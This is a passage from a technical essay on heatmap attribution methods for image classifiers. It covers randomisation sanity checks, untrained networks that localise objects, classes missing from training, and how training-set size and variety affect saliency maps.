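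$$\text{gradient: } \sum_{i:\, w^{(i)} \cdot y > 0} v_i\, w^{(i)} \qquad\qquad \text{guided: } \sum_{i:\, w^{(i)} \cdot y > 0} \max(v_i, 0)\, w^{(i)}$$

Random filters point in all directions, but the active ones all lean towards $y$, since that is what makes them active. If the weights have mean 0 and standard deviation $c$, averaging over the filters, with inactive ones counted as zero, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}(w \cdot y > 0)\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \, \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

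which is the patch itself, apart from its overall brightness. Guided backpropagation adds the active filters up with weights that are never negative, so their common lean accumulates and the patch reappears. In the gradient, $v_i$ is negative as often as it is positive. The lean cancels and leaves noise. The same thing happens at every patch, and the choice of class makes no difference, because the positive parts of the output weights have the same average for every class.

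This works because each filter covers only a few pixels, so a modest number of filters gives a good average. In the experiments, guided backpropagation on an untrained convolutional network with 256 filters produced a recognisable image of a cat, while the gradient produced noise. On a fully connected network, where every unit takes the whole picture as input, all the methods produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller picture, guided backpropagation on such a network did not match the result from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

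Training does alter the map. Trained filters respond to edges and other patterns, so smooth patches disappear and a clean outline remains, which looks more like an explanation than a copy of the photograph would. But most of this change comes from the convolutional layers. When Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights up to the last group of convolutional layers and left everything above them random, the map looked almost the same as with full training. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that a trained network labeled it a busby, a military fur hat. This changed the gradient map markedly but barely affected the guided backpropagation map.

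The plain gradient isn't always noise on an untrained network either. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one random 3 by 3 filter whose ReLU outputs are summed. In an evenly coloured area, neighbouring units are all on or all off, so every pixel there has the same gradient. At an edge, only some are on, so the gradient differs and the map traces the edge. The output weights are all equal and positive, so the cancellation that produces noise in Nie and colleagues' network cannot occur.

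### An untrained network can find the bird

*A Random CNN Sees Objects* (Cao and Wu, 2021) challenges the 2015 statement more strongly. Cao and Wu used SCDA, which adds up all the activation grids of the last convolutional layer and keeps the cells above the average. They used these cells to draw a box and counted it as correct if the area it shared with a box drawn by a person was at least half of the area the two covered together. They compared SCDA with class activation maps (CAM), a forerunner of Grad-CAM that multiplies each grid by the final layer's weight for the class before adding the grids up.

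The table gives the percentage of correct boxes on ImageNet and on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. "Trained" means trained on ImageNet, and the untrained figures are averages over three random draws of the weights.

| Network and method | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, untrained | Birds, trained | Birds, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, SCDA | 51.9 | 48.2 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| ResNet-50, CAM | 52.9 | 33.8 | 50.0 | 26.0 |
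| ViT-Base, SCDA | 50.9 | 40.5 | 48.6 | 31.9 |

Many of the photographs show one large object, which inflates these figures. A box around the entire image is correct 38.8% of the time on ImageNet and 19.1% on the birds. Over that baseline, SCDA gains 13.1 points on ImageNet with the trained ResNet-50 and 9.4 with the untrained one. On the birds, it gains 25.7 and 22.7. SCDA therefore achieves most of its gain with this network without any training. The standard deviation between draws of random weights is only 0.6 points, so the maps don't vary much from one set of weights to the next.

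Cao and Wu's explanation, which they call a conjecture, is that backgrounds tend to have less texture than objects, and that areas without texture are more likely to be switched off by ReLUs as the signal passes through more layers. A cell with many zeros gets a low sum and counts as background. They tested this by changing the network:

- With arctan in place of ReLU, the untrained network fell to 36.6% on ImageNet and 18.1% on the birds, slightly below the whole-image box on both.
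- With only the first of its five stages, it reached 41.3% and 30.5%. With the first four, it reached 47.2% and 40.1%.
- With twice as many blocks in each stage, it reached 50.0% and 45.0%.

Two stages did slightly worse than one, so the effect of depth is not perfectly regular. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that never quite reaches zero, did better than ReLU, with 51.0% and 51.6%. Units evidently don't have to switch off completely, as long as they respond weakly to the background and strongly to the object.

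Cao and Wu compared six architectures and found that those that localised objects better without training also classified better after training. AlexNet ranked lowest and Inception v3 highest. Engineers have selected these designs because they work on photographs, so a network's structure contains some information about what photographs are like. Training is therefore not the only source of useful information in a heatmap. The structure helps to separate objects from backgrounds, but a network can't identify sparrows without training.

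ViT-Base is a vision transformer, a network that cuts the picture into patches and lets each patch use information from all the others. Without training, it scored 10.4 points lower on ImageNet and 16.7 lower on the birds, much larger drops than ResNet-50's. Cao and Wu conclude that the ability to find objects without training is specific to convolutional networks. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one transformer, especially as the untrained ViT still beat the whole-image box by 12.8 points on the birds.

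### Locating an object is not explaining a class

In the ResNet-50 rows of the table, SCDA and CAM both sum the same activation grids from the same untrained network, but only CAM weights them by class. SCDA's map for a photograph is therefore the same for every class. CAM uses the final layer's weights, which here are random and of both signs, and it localises objects on ImageNet less accurately than a box around the whole image. The class-dependent part of the map is random, much as Samek and colleagues stated, so only the part that doesn't depend on the class helps locate the bird.

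Next to their random heatmap for the digit 3, Samek and colleagues show one that covers the entire digit. They reject it as an explanation because highlighting all the ink does not show what separates a 3 from an 8 or a 9. To show that, a heatmap has to mark the horizontal bar and the missing strokes on the left. An untrained network with SCDA might well outline the digit, but it would not identify the missing strokes.

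An easy check is to see whether the heatmap changes when a different class is chosen. Nie and colleagues did this for 10,000 ImageNet pictures, choosing two classes at random for each. The maps for the two classes differed much more with gradients than with guided backpropagation or deconvolution, in both a trained and an untrained network. A map has to change with the class to explain it, but the change may only be from one kind of noise to another.

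### Objections to the randomisation tests

The randomisation test and tests of faithfulness can rank heatmap methods very differently. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared the two kinds of test on ImageNet photographs. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the 30 patches that a heatmap ranked highest with blurred copies, one at a time, and recorded how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on this measure, but did worse than them in the randomisation test. Several of these researchers had helped to develop LRP and so had an interest in defending it, but readers can check their arguments for themselves.

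One argument concerns noise. For each pair of patches $A$ and $B$, SSIM takes a term that compares their averages and multiplies it by

$$\frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)}{c + \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B)}$$

where $c$ is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, their covariance is zero and this fraction almost vanishes. A "method" that ignored the network and returned fresh random numbers each time would therefore get a nearly perfect mark. The comparison with random noise that Adebayo and colleagues used to calibrate their measures confirms this, with an average SSIM of less than 0.001. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are themselves rather noisy, so part of their good showing may be due to noise and not to sensitivity to what the network has learned.

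Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map *should* stay partly the same when only some layers are randomised. A network with randomised upper layers has the form $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the intact lower layers and $g$ is the random upper ones. If $\phi$ does not respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of $g$ can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map has to leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised a network's upper layers, the lake, the grass and areas of skin stayed irrelevant in its LRP maps.

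Strong activations also tend to stay important when all the weights are redrawn at random. Suppose a unit receives input from two equally large groups of units, one with activations ten times as high as the other. If the strong group's contribution is positive after the redraw, a theorem in the same paper implies that the weak group has only about a 3% chance of matching it. The output may therefore change completely while the same regions of the picture still contribute most to it.

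In networks with skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer may have little effect on the output. After Binder and colleagues randomised one of the last layers of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes were still strongly correlated with the original ones. The LRP map barely changed, which was correct because the network was still producing similar scores.

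These arguments are convincing for the early stages of the test, when most of the network is intact, but less so at the end, when no trained weights remain. A map that still looks the same by then contains nothing the network learned, even if it correctly shows where the activations are high. Binder and colleagues recommend the test as a yes-or-no check for whether randomisation has any effect, but object to using it to rank methods that pass.

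They also suggest fixing the test by measuring similarity only over pixels to which the intact layers respond, and by leaving out the part of the map that comes through skip connections. They admit that such corrections are hard to define in general and have to be adapted to each architecture. The test would then lose its main attraction, which is that anyone can apply it to any model. They think randomising from the bottom up might be more informative, because it removes the strong activations at the source.

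The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) constructed pictures that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. It trained networks of the same design to name either a shape or a digit in the same picture. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. These tasks gave no reason to prefer one method to the other.

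This result is probably compatible with the finding that guided backpropagation only redraws the picture, although the two seem to conflict. Trained layers filter out some patches, and a network whose task never requires the digit can learn to suppress it early on. Guided backpropagation would then redraw the picture without the digit. The map would reflect training to that extent but still look much the same for every class. In ordinary photographs of a single object, the network has little to suppress except the background, which an untrained network also weakens.

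### LRP and transformers since 2025

Why LRP reacts so little to random weights is still under study. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, examine a version of LRP that treats positive and negative contributions separately. In its simplest form it ignores the negative ones, and each unit passes its relevance down in shares that add up to 1:

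$$R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j \frac{\max(a_i w_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_{i'} \max(a_{i'} w_{i'j}, 0)}\, R_j^{(l+1)}$$

Multiplying all the weights by ten leaves the shares unchanged but multiplies the gradient by ten at every layer. If the output starts with a relevance of 1, every score in the lower layers stays between 0 and 1, however large the weights are. The paper attributes LRP's low sensitivity in randomisation tests to this.

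The explanation seems incomplete, because limiting the size of the scores does not determine their pattern, and the 2022 comparison had already rescaled the maps before measuring similarity. The lack of negative shares may matter more. With random weights, positive shares can't cancel, so relevance should on average go to the units with the highest activations, much as in guided backpropagation.

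*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to HiT, a transformer image classifier designed so that its decisions can be traced to patches of the picture. Randomising HiT's layers changed its heatmaps considerably: rank correlations with the original maps were low, and ordinary correlations were somewhat higher. The paper takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model really uses. But pure noise would have been at least as dissimilar, so the result supports only the conclusion that the maps depend on HiT's weights in some way. A perturbation test would be needed to check whether they mark what HiT used.

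### In what sense the statement holds

A random classifier gives a random heatmap if "random" heatmap means one unrelated to the classes. A heatmap from an untrained network, or from one trained on shuffled labels, can show the digit in the image but not what makes it a 3. If "random" means that the heatmap looks like noise, the claim is true for some combinations of method and network, such as the gradient on many untrained networks, and false for others. The noise in those cases is not a defect of the method, because the gradient is the correct derivative of a function that has nothing to do with the classes.

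A recognisable object in a heatmap is weak evidence that a network has learned anything, because an untrained network's heatmap may show the same object. Computing the same map for several untrained copies of the network takes little computation and shows what their maps have in common. If the object appears in those maps too, it is not a result of training. A feature that appears only in the trained network's map may reflect learning, provided that it stands out from the differences among the untrained copies' maps.

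## What does the heatmap show when a class was missing from training?

The 2015 paper's example of a missing class is the digit 3. An 8 has two strokes on the left, a 9 has only the upper one and a 3 has neither, so the evidence for a 3 is mostly the absence of those strokes. Samek and colleagues argued, without testing it, that a classifier trained without 3s cannot learn that these gaps matter. Digits are simple enough that we can check this by hand, and the argument is right for some training sets but too strong for others.

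### A 3 on a seven-segment display

A pocket calculator forms each digit from seven strokes, each lit or unlit. The 3, 8 and 9 share five lit strokes (top, middle, bottom and the two on the right) and differ only in the two on the left.

Suppose we train a linear classifier to tell 9s from 8s, with equal numbers of each. A lit stroke counts as 1 and an unlit one as 0, and we subtract each stroke's average over the training set, a common way to prepare data. The upper-left stroke is lit in every 8 and every 9, so after the subtraction it is always 0. The lower-left stroke becomes 0.5 for an 8 and −0.5 for a 9. All the weights start at zero, and each training step changes the weight of stroke $i$ in proportion to

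$$\sum_n (t_n - p_n)\,(x_{n,i} - \bar{x}_i)$$

where $t_n$ is 1 if training example $n$ is a 9 and 0 if it is an 8, $p_n$ is the classifier's current probability that it is a 9, and $\bar{x}_i$ is the stroke's average. For the upper-left stroke every term of this sum is zero, so its weight stays at zero however long the training lasts. The same is true of the five shared strokes. Only the lower-left weight moves. If we stop when it reaches −4, the score for "9" is

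$$s = -4\,(x_{\text{lower left}} - 0.5)$$

An 8 scores −2 and a 9 scores 2, which corresponds to an 88% probability of being a 9. A 3 also lacks the lower-left stroke, so it scores 2 as well. For the 3, gradient times input attributes the whole score to the missing lower-left stroke and nothing to the missing upper-left stroke, which is the only one that distinguishes a 3 from a 9. The heatmap is completely faithful to the classifier, which uses only the lower-left stroke.

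Now add 3s to the training data and train a separate classifier for each pair of digits. Between 3s and 9s, the lower-left stroke never varies, so its weight stays at zero and the upper-left stroke carries the whole decision:

| Trained on | Digit shown | Class explained | Score of upper-left stroke | Score of lower-left stroke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 and 9 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
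| 3 and 9 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The last two rows explain the same picture with the same method, and the maps have nothing in common. (A single classifier with one score for each of the three digits is less tidy. When it compares 3 with 9, it also counts the missing lower-left stroke slightly in favour of 9, since that gap is what tells a 9 from an 8.)

### Weights that training never changed

The example started from zero weights, but neural networks start from random ones. A weight whose input never varies in training then keeps its random value. Suppose the upper-left weight in the classifier for 8 and 9 started at 1 or at −1 instead of 0. On a 3, the centred value of that stroke is −1, which gives:

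| Starting weight | Score of missing upper-left stroke | Score of missing lower-left stroke | Total for "9" | Probability of "9" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 95% |

With a starting weight of 1, the map correctly shows a missing upper-left stroke as evidence against a 9, but only by chance. With a starting weight of −1, it shows the same gap as evidence for a 9, and the classifier is more confident that the 3 is a 9 than it is about any real 9. Any given 8 or 9 gets the same score from all three classifiers, so testing accuracy on those digits can't distinguish them.

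How often this happens depends on the network. Many training procedures include weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero and so gradually removes unused starting values. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so a filter for vertical strokes can learn from strokes anywhere in it. The problem is clearest in fully connected networks. The corner pixels of handwritten digits are nearly always black, and if black is encoded as zero, the weights for those pixels hardly change in training. A stray mark in the corner of a test picture then gets an essentially random score.

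### What the other nine digits teach

A classifier that has seen only 8s and 9s is an extreme case. Leave out only the 3s from the ten digits, and the upper-left stroke does vary, because it is lit in 0, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9 but not in 1, 2 or 7. Take a linear classifier with one score per class, again with zero starting weights and equal numbers of each digit. Its first training step makes the weights for class 9 proportional to the difference between a 9 and the average digit. On a 3, these weights give the two gaps the following scores, up to a common factor:

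$$\text{upper left: } \Big(1 - \tfrac{6}{9}\Big)\Big(0 - \tfrac{6}{9}\Big) \approx -0.22 \qquad \text{lower left: } \Big(0 - \tfrac{4}{9}\Big)\Big(0 - \tfrac{4}{9}\Big) \approx 0.20$$

So the missing upper-left stroke counts against a 9 and the missing lower-left stroke counts for it, although the classifier has never seen a 3. The signs are the same in the LRP map that Samek and colleagues drew for a 3 explained as a 9, using a network that had seen 3s. Later training steps will change the sizes of the scores and could change more than that, but the first step is enough to show that a classifier can learn from other digits which strokes a 9 needs.

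The classifier can learn from the 1s, 2s and 7s that a missing upper-left stroke is evidence against a 9, so the 2015 argument is too strong if it means that the classifier can't learn anything about the gaps. But the classifier can't learn that the two gaps together are evidence for a 3, because it has no output for a 3.

### Explaining by what is absent

Some methods search for absent evidence directly. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) borrow the term "pertinent negative" from medicine, where it means a symptom whose absence supports the diagnosis. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of chills and sputum points to flu. In one of their pictures of a 3, the pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top. If the line were there, the network would call the digit a 5.

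To find a pertinent negative for a picture $x_0$ that the network assigns to class $t_0$, they look for an addition $\delta$, restricted to the empty parts of the picture, that minimises

$$c\,\max\Big\{P_{t_0}(x_0+\delta) - \max_{i \neq t_0} P_i(x_0+\delta),\, -\kappa\Big\} + \beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\,\lVert x_0+\delta - \mathrm{AE}(x_0+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $P_i$ is the network's score for class $i$. The first term falls as the score of another class rises relative to that of $t_0$, and stops falling once that class leads by $\kappa$. The next two terms keep the addition small and confined to few pixels. The last term uses an autoencoder (AE), a network that learns to reproduce its training images. The autoencoder tends to alter unrealistic images, so this term favours additions that produce an image resembling a real digit.

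Dhurandhar and colleagues distinguish pertinent negatives, which are absences that support the class, from negative scores in an LRP map, which count against it. They report that LRP did not highlight the missing line in their example of a 3. But LRP can give an absence a positive score. It did so when Samek and colleagues mapped the evidence for 9 in an image of a 3, where it highlighted the lower-left gap that distinguishes a 9 from an 8.

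The method cannot make up for a missing class, because the inner maximum runs only over classes the network has outputs for. If the classifier for 8 and 9 is shown a 3 and answers "9", the pertinent negative is the lower-left stroke, which would change the answer to "8". Adding the upper-left stroke would not change the answer. Once 3s are in the training data, the answer is "3" and the pertinent negative is the upper-left stroke, since adding it produces a 9. The autoencoder also depends on the training data. If it was not trained on 3s either, it will probably favour additions that turn the picture into a digit it can reproduce.

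### Erasing a class after training

One could test the 2015 example directly by training a network on nine digits, showing it the tenth and computing the heatmap. Research on machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained network behave as if it had never seen certain data, already uses networks like this. Its ideal comparison is a network retrained from scratch without the class. But *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) says that earlier work had largely overlooked how these retrained networks behave on pictures of the missing class.

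*Zero-shot Class Unlearning via Layer-wise Relevance Analysis and Neuronal Path Perturbation* (2024) makes a network unlearn a class by using relevance scores to find the units that the class depends on, and then disturbing them. On handwritten digits, the heatmaps changed more noticeably for the erased class than for the others. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the heatmaps changed relatively little, although the network effectively stopped recognising the erased classes.

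That second result fits a distinction in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026). A network may stop predicting a class while its inner layers still hold features that distinguish it. The simplest way to cause this is to lower the class's bias. Suppose a linear classifier scores class $c$ as $w_c \cdot x + b_c$. If we lower $b_c$ far enough, the classifier never predicts $c$ again, but the gradient of the score is still $w_c$, so the gradient map for $c$ doesn't change. The maps of a network with a class erased therefore tell us little about the effect of leaving that class out of training, unless we compare them with the maps of a network retrained without it.

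### The map explains some other class

If a class was missing from training, the classifier normally has no output for it, and an attribution method needs an output to explain. Software usually picks the class with the highest score. If the missing class was 3, the heatmap for a picture of a 3 may therefore show the evidence for a 9, and it would be a mistake to read it as showing what makes the picture a 3.

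The heatmap can still look sensible. In *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction*, Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018) trained a network to hide the parts of a picture that any classifier could use, whatever the class. When trained on only some ImageNet classes, it located objects from the other classes nearly as well as objects from the classes it had seen, though the gap grew as the training set shrank. Like the untrained networks that outlined birds, this network found objects without explaining any classifier's decision.

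In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested what happens to attribution maps when all the classes are unfamiliar to the network. They computed heatmaps for pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST, first with a network trained on that dataset and then with networks trained on other data, such as handwritten digits or ImageNet photographs. The table compares the two sets of maps by visual similarity (SSIM) and rank correlation, averaged over 190 pictures.

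| Method | SSIM, digit network | Rank correlation, digit network | SSIM, ImageNet network | Rank correlation, ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Although the maps from the first three methods look fairly similar, their pixel rankings agree no more than chance would predict. A network trained only on digits can produce a plausible map of a shirt, but the map explains why the network classified the shirt as, say, an 8. Guided backpropagation shows the most agreement with the digit network on both measures, as expected of a method that mostly reproduces its input.

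We can't attribute the near-zero correlations entirely to the missing classes, because two networks trained on the same clothes may also rank pixels differently. The similarity is the more useful result, because it means that looking at the map is a poor way to notice that a picture shows something the network has never learned.

The same paper includes a study in which 54 people played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the network's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. The classifier recognised ten breeds. In one condition the dogs belonged to other breeds, so every prediction was wrong. Participants did not recommend the classifier in that condition because of the wrong labels, not because of the heatmaps.

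This probably makes people look better at spotting a missing class than they are, because most of us can see that a dog is not a pug. Adebayo and colleagues note that it is unclear whether people would still rely on the labels in a task where they have no expertise. Someone who cannot judge the label has only the map and the network's confidence to go on, and both may look normal.

### Can a computer spot the unfamiliar map?

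*GAIA* (2023) detects pictures whose class is not on the network's list by using attribution gradients, which a person viewing the heatmap never sees. It starts from the observation that a Grad-CAM map picks out the object for an ImageNet class but can be a meaningless scatter for a nature photograph from outside those classes. It traces this difference to two abnormalities in the gradients that Grad-CAM averages over the network's inner grids.

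The first is a shortage of zeros. In a ReLU network, many cells of a grid have a gradient of exactly zero for the predicted class, because every path from them to the output is switched off. Unfamiliar pictures have far fewer such cells. GAIA-Z, the version of the detector based on this, computes the share of nonzero gradients in grid $k$ of layer $l$, which has $W \times H$ cells, and combines the shares from all the grids into one score:

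$$e_{kl} = \frac{1}{WH}\,\Big|\Big\{(i,j) : \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^{kl}_{ij}} \neq 0\Big\}\Big|, \qquad \text{score} = \sqrt{\sum_{k,l} e_{kl}^2}$$

If the score exceeds a threshold, the picture counts as unknown. The other version, GAIA-A, uses the average gradient of each grid, which is Grad-CAM's weight $\alpha_k$. These averages are more extreme for unfamiliar pictures.

*GAIA* also offers a partial theoretical explanation. It proves that a feature whose derivative is always zero should get an importance of zero. This links the missing zeros to messy maps but doesn't show why an unfamiliar picture should have fewer zeros. The paper attributes this to the network's uncertainty, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

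To compare detectors, set the threshold so that 95% of known pictures pass, and count how many unknown pictures also pass. Lower is better, and a detector that guessed would let 95% through. The table gives averages over several collections of unknown pictures, with the better of the two versions of GAIA in each row:

| Known classes | Network | GAIA | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 3.3% | 26.4% |
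| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-40 | 18.0% | 37.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 29.1% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-40 | 36.3% | 66.1% |
| ImageNet | BiT-S | 37.4% | 32.2% |

GAIA's gain is large on small images. On ImageNet, an earlier method did slightly better, though unlike GAIA it has a setting that needs careful tuning. Taking the better version of GAIA in each row also slightly overstates its performance, because a user would have to choose one version in advance.

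These tests are easier than the missing 3 in that the unknown pictures often differ from the known ones in style as well as class. For example, a network trained on CIFAR-100 may be tested on photographs of house numbers. With WideResNet-40, GAIA-Z failed to flag 15% of the house numbers and 87% of the pictures from TinyImageNet, which shows everyday objects much as CIFAR-100 does. A 3 among other handwritten digits would surely be closer to the TinyImageNet case. Known classes photographed in an unfamiliar way are a separate problem, which concerns the variety of the training data.

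Two further results from *GAIA* suggest why a viewer can miss what the detector finds. On ImageNet, GAIA-A failed to flag 37% of the unknown pictures when it combined gradients for all 1,000 classes, but 71% when it used only the top class, which is the one a displayed heatmap normally explains. The abnormality is also strongest near the output. With gradients from the last of the network's four blocks, GAIA-Z ranked a random known and a random unknown picture in the right order 87% of the time. With gradients from the first block, which is closest to the pixels, the figure fell to 50%, the same as chance.

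The detector performs worse on vision transformers because, according to the paper, attribution methods are difficult to apply to them.

### New classes on old features

A network has often learned something useful about a class that was missing from training, although the discussion so far assumes it has not. "Missing" can mean that the class had no label but its features appeared in pictures of other classes, where the network could learn them, or that the features never varied in a way that training could use.

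Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, the paper that introduced class activation maps, showed how much is possible in the first situation. They trained a network on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with a last convolutional layer whose grids $f_k$ are averaged into one number each. To add new classes, they left all of those layers as they were and fitted only a new linear classifier to the averages. Its weights $w_k^c$ for a new class $c$ then give a map straight away:

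$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(x,y)$$

The values in this map add up to the class score, apart from the bias and a constant factor, so the map shows exactly how much each cell of the last grids contributed to the decision.

Zhou and colleagues used this on 200 species of birds. The new classifier named the species correctly in 63.0% of the test pictures, and a box drawn around the strong part of the map located the bird in 41.0%, against 5.5% by chance. Cao and Wu's untrained ResNet-50 later located birds about as well, which makes the 41.0% less impressive. ImageNet also contains dozens of bird classes, so the network had already been trained on many pictures of birds. When Zhou and colleagues cropped the pictures to the boxes and fitted the classifier again, accuracy rose to 67.8%, which is better evidence that the maps were useful for telling species apart. With boxes drawn by people,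 accuracy reached 70.5%.

Zhou and colleagues' examples with other kinds of classes are harder to explain as outlining. For human actions, the maps marked the mop in "cleaning the floor" and the pan and bowl in "cooking", not only the person. A classifier fitted to distinguish 350 street photographs containing text from outdoor scenes produced maps that highlighted the text, although ImageNet training had not taught the network to detect text. They did not keep separate test pictures for the text experiment, and did not use perturbation to measure how faithful these maps were. Still, the action maps marked objects that help identify the action, which is the kind of evidence one would hope to see.

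This shows that a network can need surprisingly little from the missing class itself. Training on a thousand kinds of object produces features varied enough to include one for a mop, and the labelled examples of the new classes only have to show which features go with which class. This doesn't refute the 2015 argument, because the new linear classifier is still trained on those examples.

The seven-segment display also shows when this fails. Suppose the earlier layers were trained on 8s and 9s, and their output $\phi(x)$ encodes only the state of the lower-left stroke. Then $\phi(3) = \phi(9)$, so every classifier fitted on top gives a 3 and a 9 the same score, however many labelled 3s it is trained on. No heatmap of such a classifier can mark the upper-left gap as the reason for choosing 3 over 9. For a heatmap to do that, we would have to retrain the earlier layers as well.

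Image-text models don't need even the new linear classifier. A model such as OpenAI's CLIP learns from captioned pictures to give a high score to a picture and a phrase that belong together. Its score for a class measures the match between the picture and a phrase such as "a photo of an okapi", so we can compute a heatmap for any class we can name, even one missing from training. The heatmap may not mean anything, though, because even a made-up word gets a score and therefore a heatmap. It is also hard to establish that a given class was missing from the training data, because the captions typically come from the web in enormous numbers.

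## Does more, or more varied, training data give better heatmaps?

A training set may include every class but have too few examples of some, or examples that are too similar. These two problems are hard to test separately because a larger data set usually also contains more varied pictures, and both size and variety tend to raise accuracy. If heatmaps improve as a data set grows, the cause could be size, variety or accuracy.

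### Number and variety in a linear model

A model with only two inputs shows how number and variety differ. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, $m$ their average and $d = x_1 - x_2$ their difference. The model computes a score and has the following gradients:

$$f = a\,m + b\,d, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = \frac{a}{2} + b, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2} = \frac{a}{2} - b$$

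Suppose that the true values are $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, so both pixels should get a gradient of 1. We estimate $a$ and $b$ by least squares from $n$ examples whose scores contain random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $m$ and $d$ are uncorrelated, the typical error in $b$ is

$$\mathrm{SE}(b) \approx \frac{\sigma}{s_d \sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of $d$ in the training data. On new pictures of the same kind, this error typically shifts the score by $\mathrm{SE}(b) \times s_d = \sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which does not depend on $s_d$. With $\sigma = 1$, the errors are:

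| Examples $n$ | Variety $s_d$ | Error in each gradient due to $b$ | Error in the score due to $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

In the second row, the pixels could easily get gradients of 2 and 0 instead of 1 and 1, even though the scores are as accurate as in the first row. We could fix the map by collecting a hundred times as many pictures, or by using the same number of pictures but with neighbouring pixels that differ ten times as much. If neighbouring pixels never differ, collecting more pictures won't fix the map. We can't detect the problem by measuring accuracy unless the test pictures are more varied than the training pictures.

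### Circles, ellipses and squares

Binder, Bockmayr and colleagues (2018) ran a small experiment on training set size, reported in the supplement to their breast cancer study, *Towards computational fluorescence microscopy*. They had trained classifiers to predict molecular properties of tumours from microscope images. Many of these classifiers did only moderately better than chance, so the researchers wanted to know whether a weak classifier's heatmaps are still worth looking at. To test this, they generated images for which they knew the right answer.

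Each picture was 300 pixels square and showed about 15 grey shapes with black edges on a white background, slightly blurred. The shapes were circles, ellipses and squares, which stood for different types of cell. A picture's score depended on how many of each it contained:

$$\text{score} = 0.6 \times \text{ellipses} + 0.3 \times \text{circles} + 0 \times \text{squares} + \text{noise}$$

Pictures above the median counted as "high" and the rest as "low". The noise added less than 0.4 in total, little more than one extra circle would add, so it could change the label only for pictures near the median. The ground-truth heatmap was 1 on ellipses, 0.5 on circles and 0 everywhere else.

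Binder and colleagues trained support vector machines, an older type of classifier that looks for the widest possible margin between two classes. They used summaries of small edge patterns in each picture as inputs, not the pixels. The three training sets had 100, 500 and 1,500 pictures, and each larger set included the smaller ones. They made the heatmaps with a version of LRP for this type of classifier. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on high pictures and the accuracy on low pictures, so guessing gives 0.5. "True labels" are the labels without the noise.

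| Training pictures | 100 | 500 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, noisy labels | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Balanced accuracy, true labels | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With 100 training pictures, most of the positive scores in the maps already fell on circles and ellipses. With more pictures, these scores became more concentrated on those shapes, the difference between ellipses and circles became clearer, and the squares lost relevance. The change in the squares is the most informative because they have black edges like the other shapes, so an edge filter would mark them too. Between 500 and 1,500 pictures, the maps and the accuracy on the true labels hardly changed.

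But Binder and colleagues compared the heatmaps from the three training-set sizes by eye, and illustrated the comparison with one representative picture. They had ground-truth maps for all 100 test pictures, so they could have measured how closely each set of heatmaps matched them. Their statistical test used only the classifier trained on 100 pictures. They divided the test pictures into 3,600 windows of 50 by 50 pixels and checked whether windows with relevant shapes also had a signal in the heatmap. Of the 1,436 windows with such shapes, 99% had a signal, compared with 21% of the others. That is far from chance, but the windows were more than twice as wide as a typical circle, and the test didn't measure whether ellipses scored higher than circles.

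The ground truth is also less certain than it looks. If a picture has exactly 15 shapes, of which $e$ are ellipses, $c$ circles and $s$ squares, then $c = 15 - e - s$ and

$$0.6\,e + 0.3\,c = 4.5 + 0.3\,e - 0.3\,s$$

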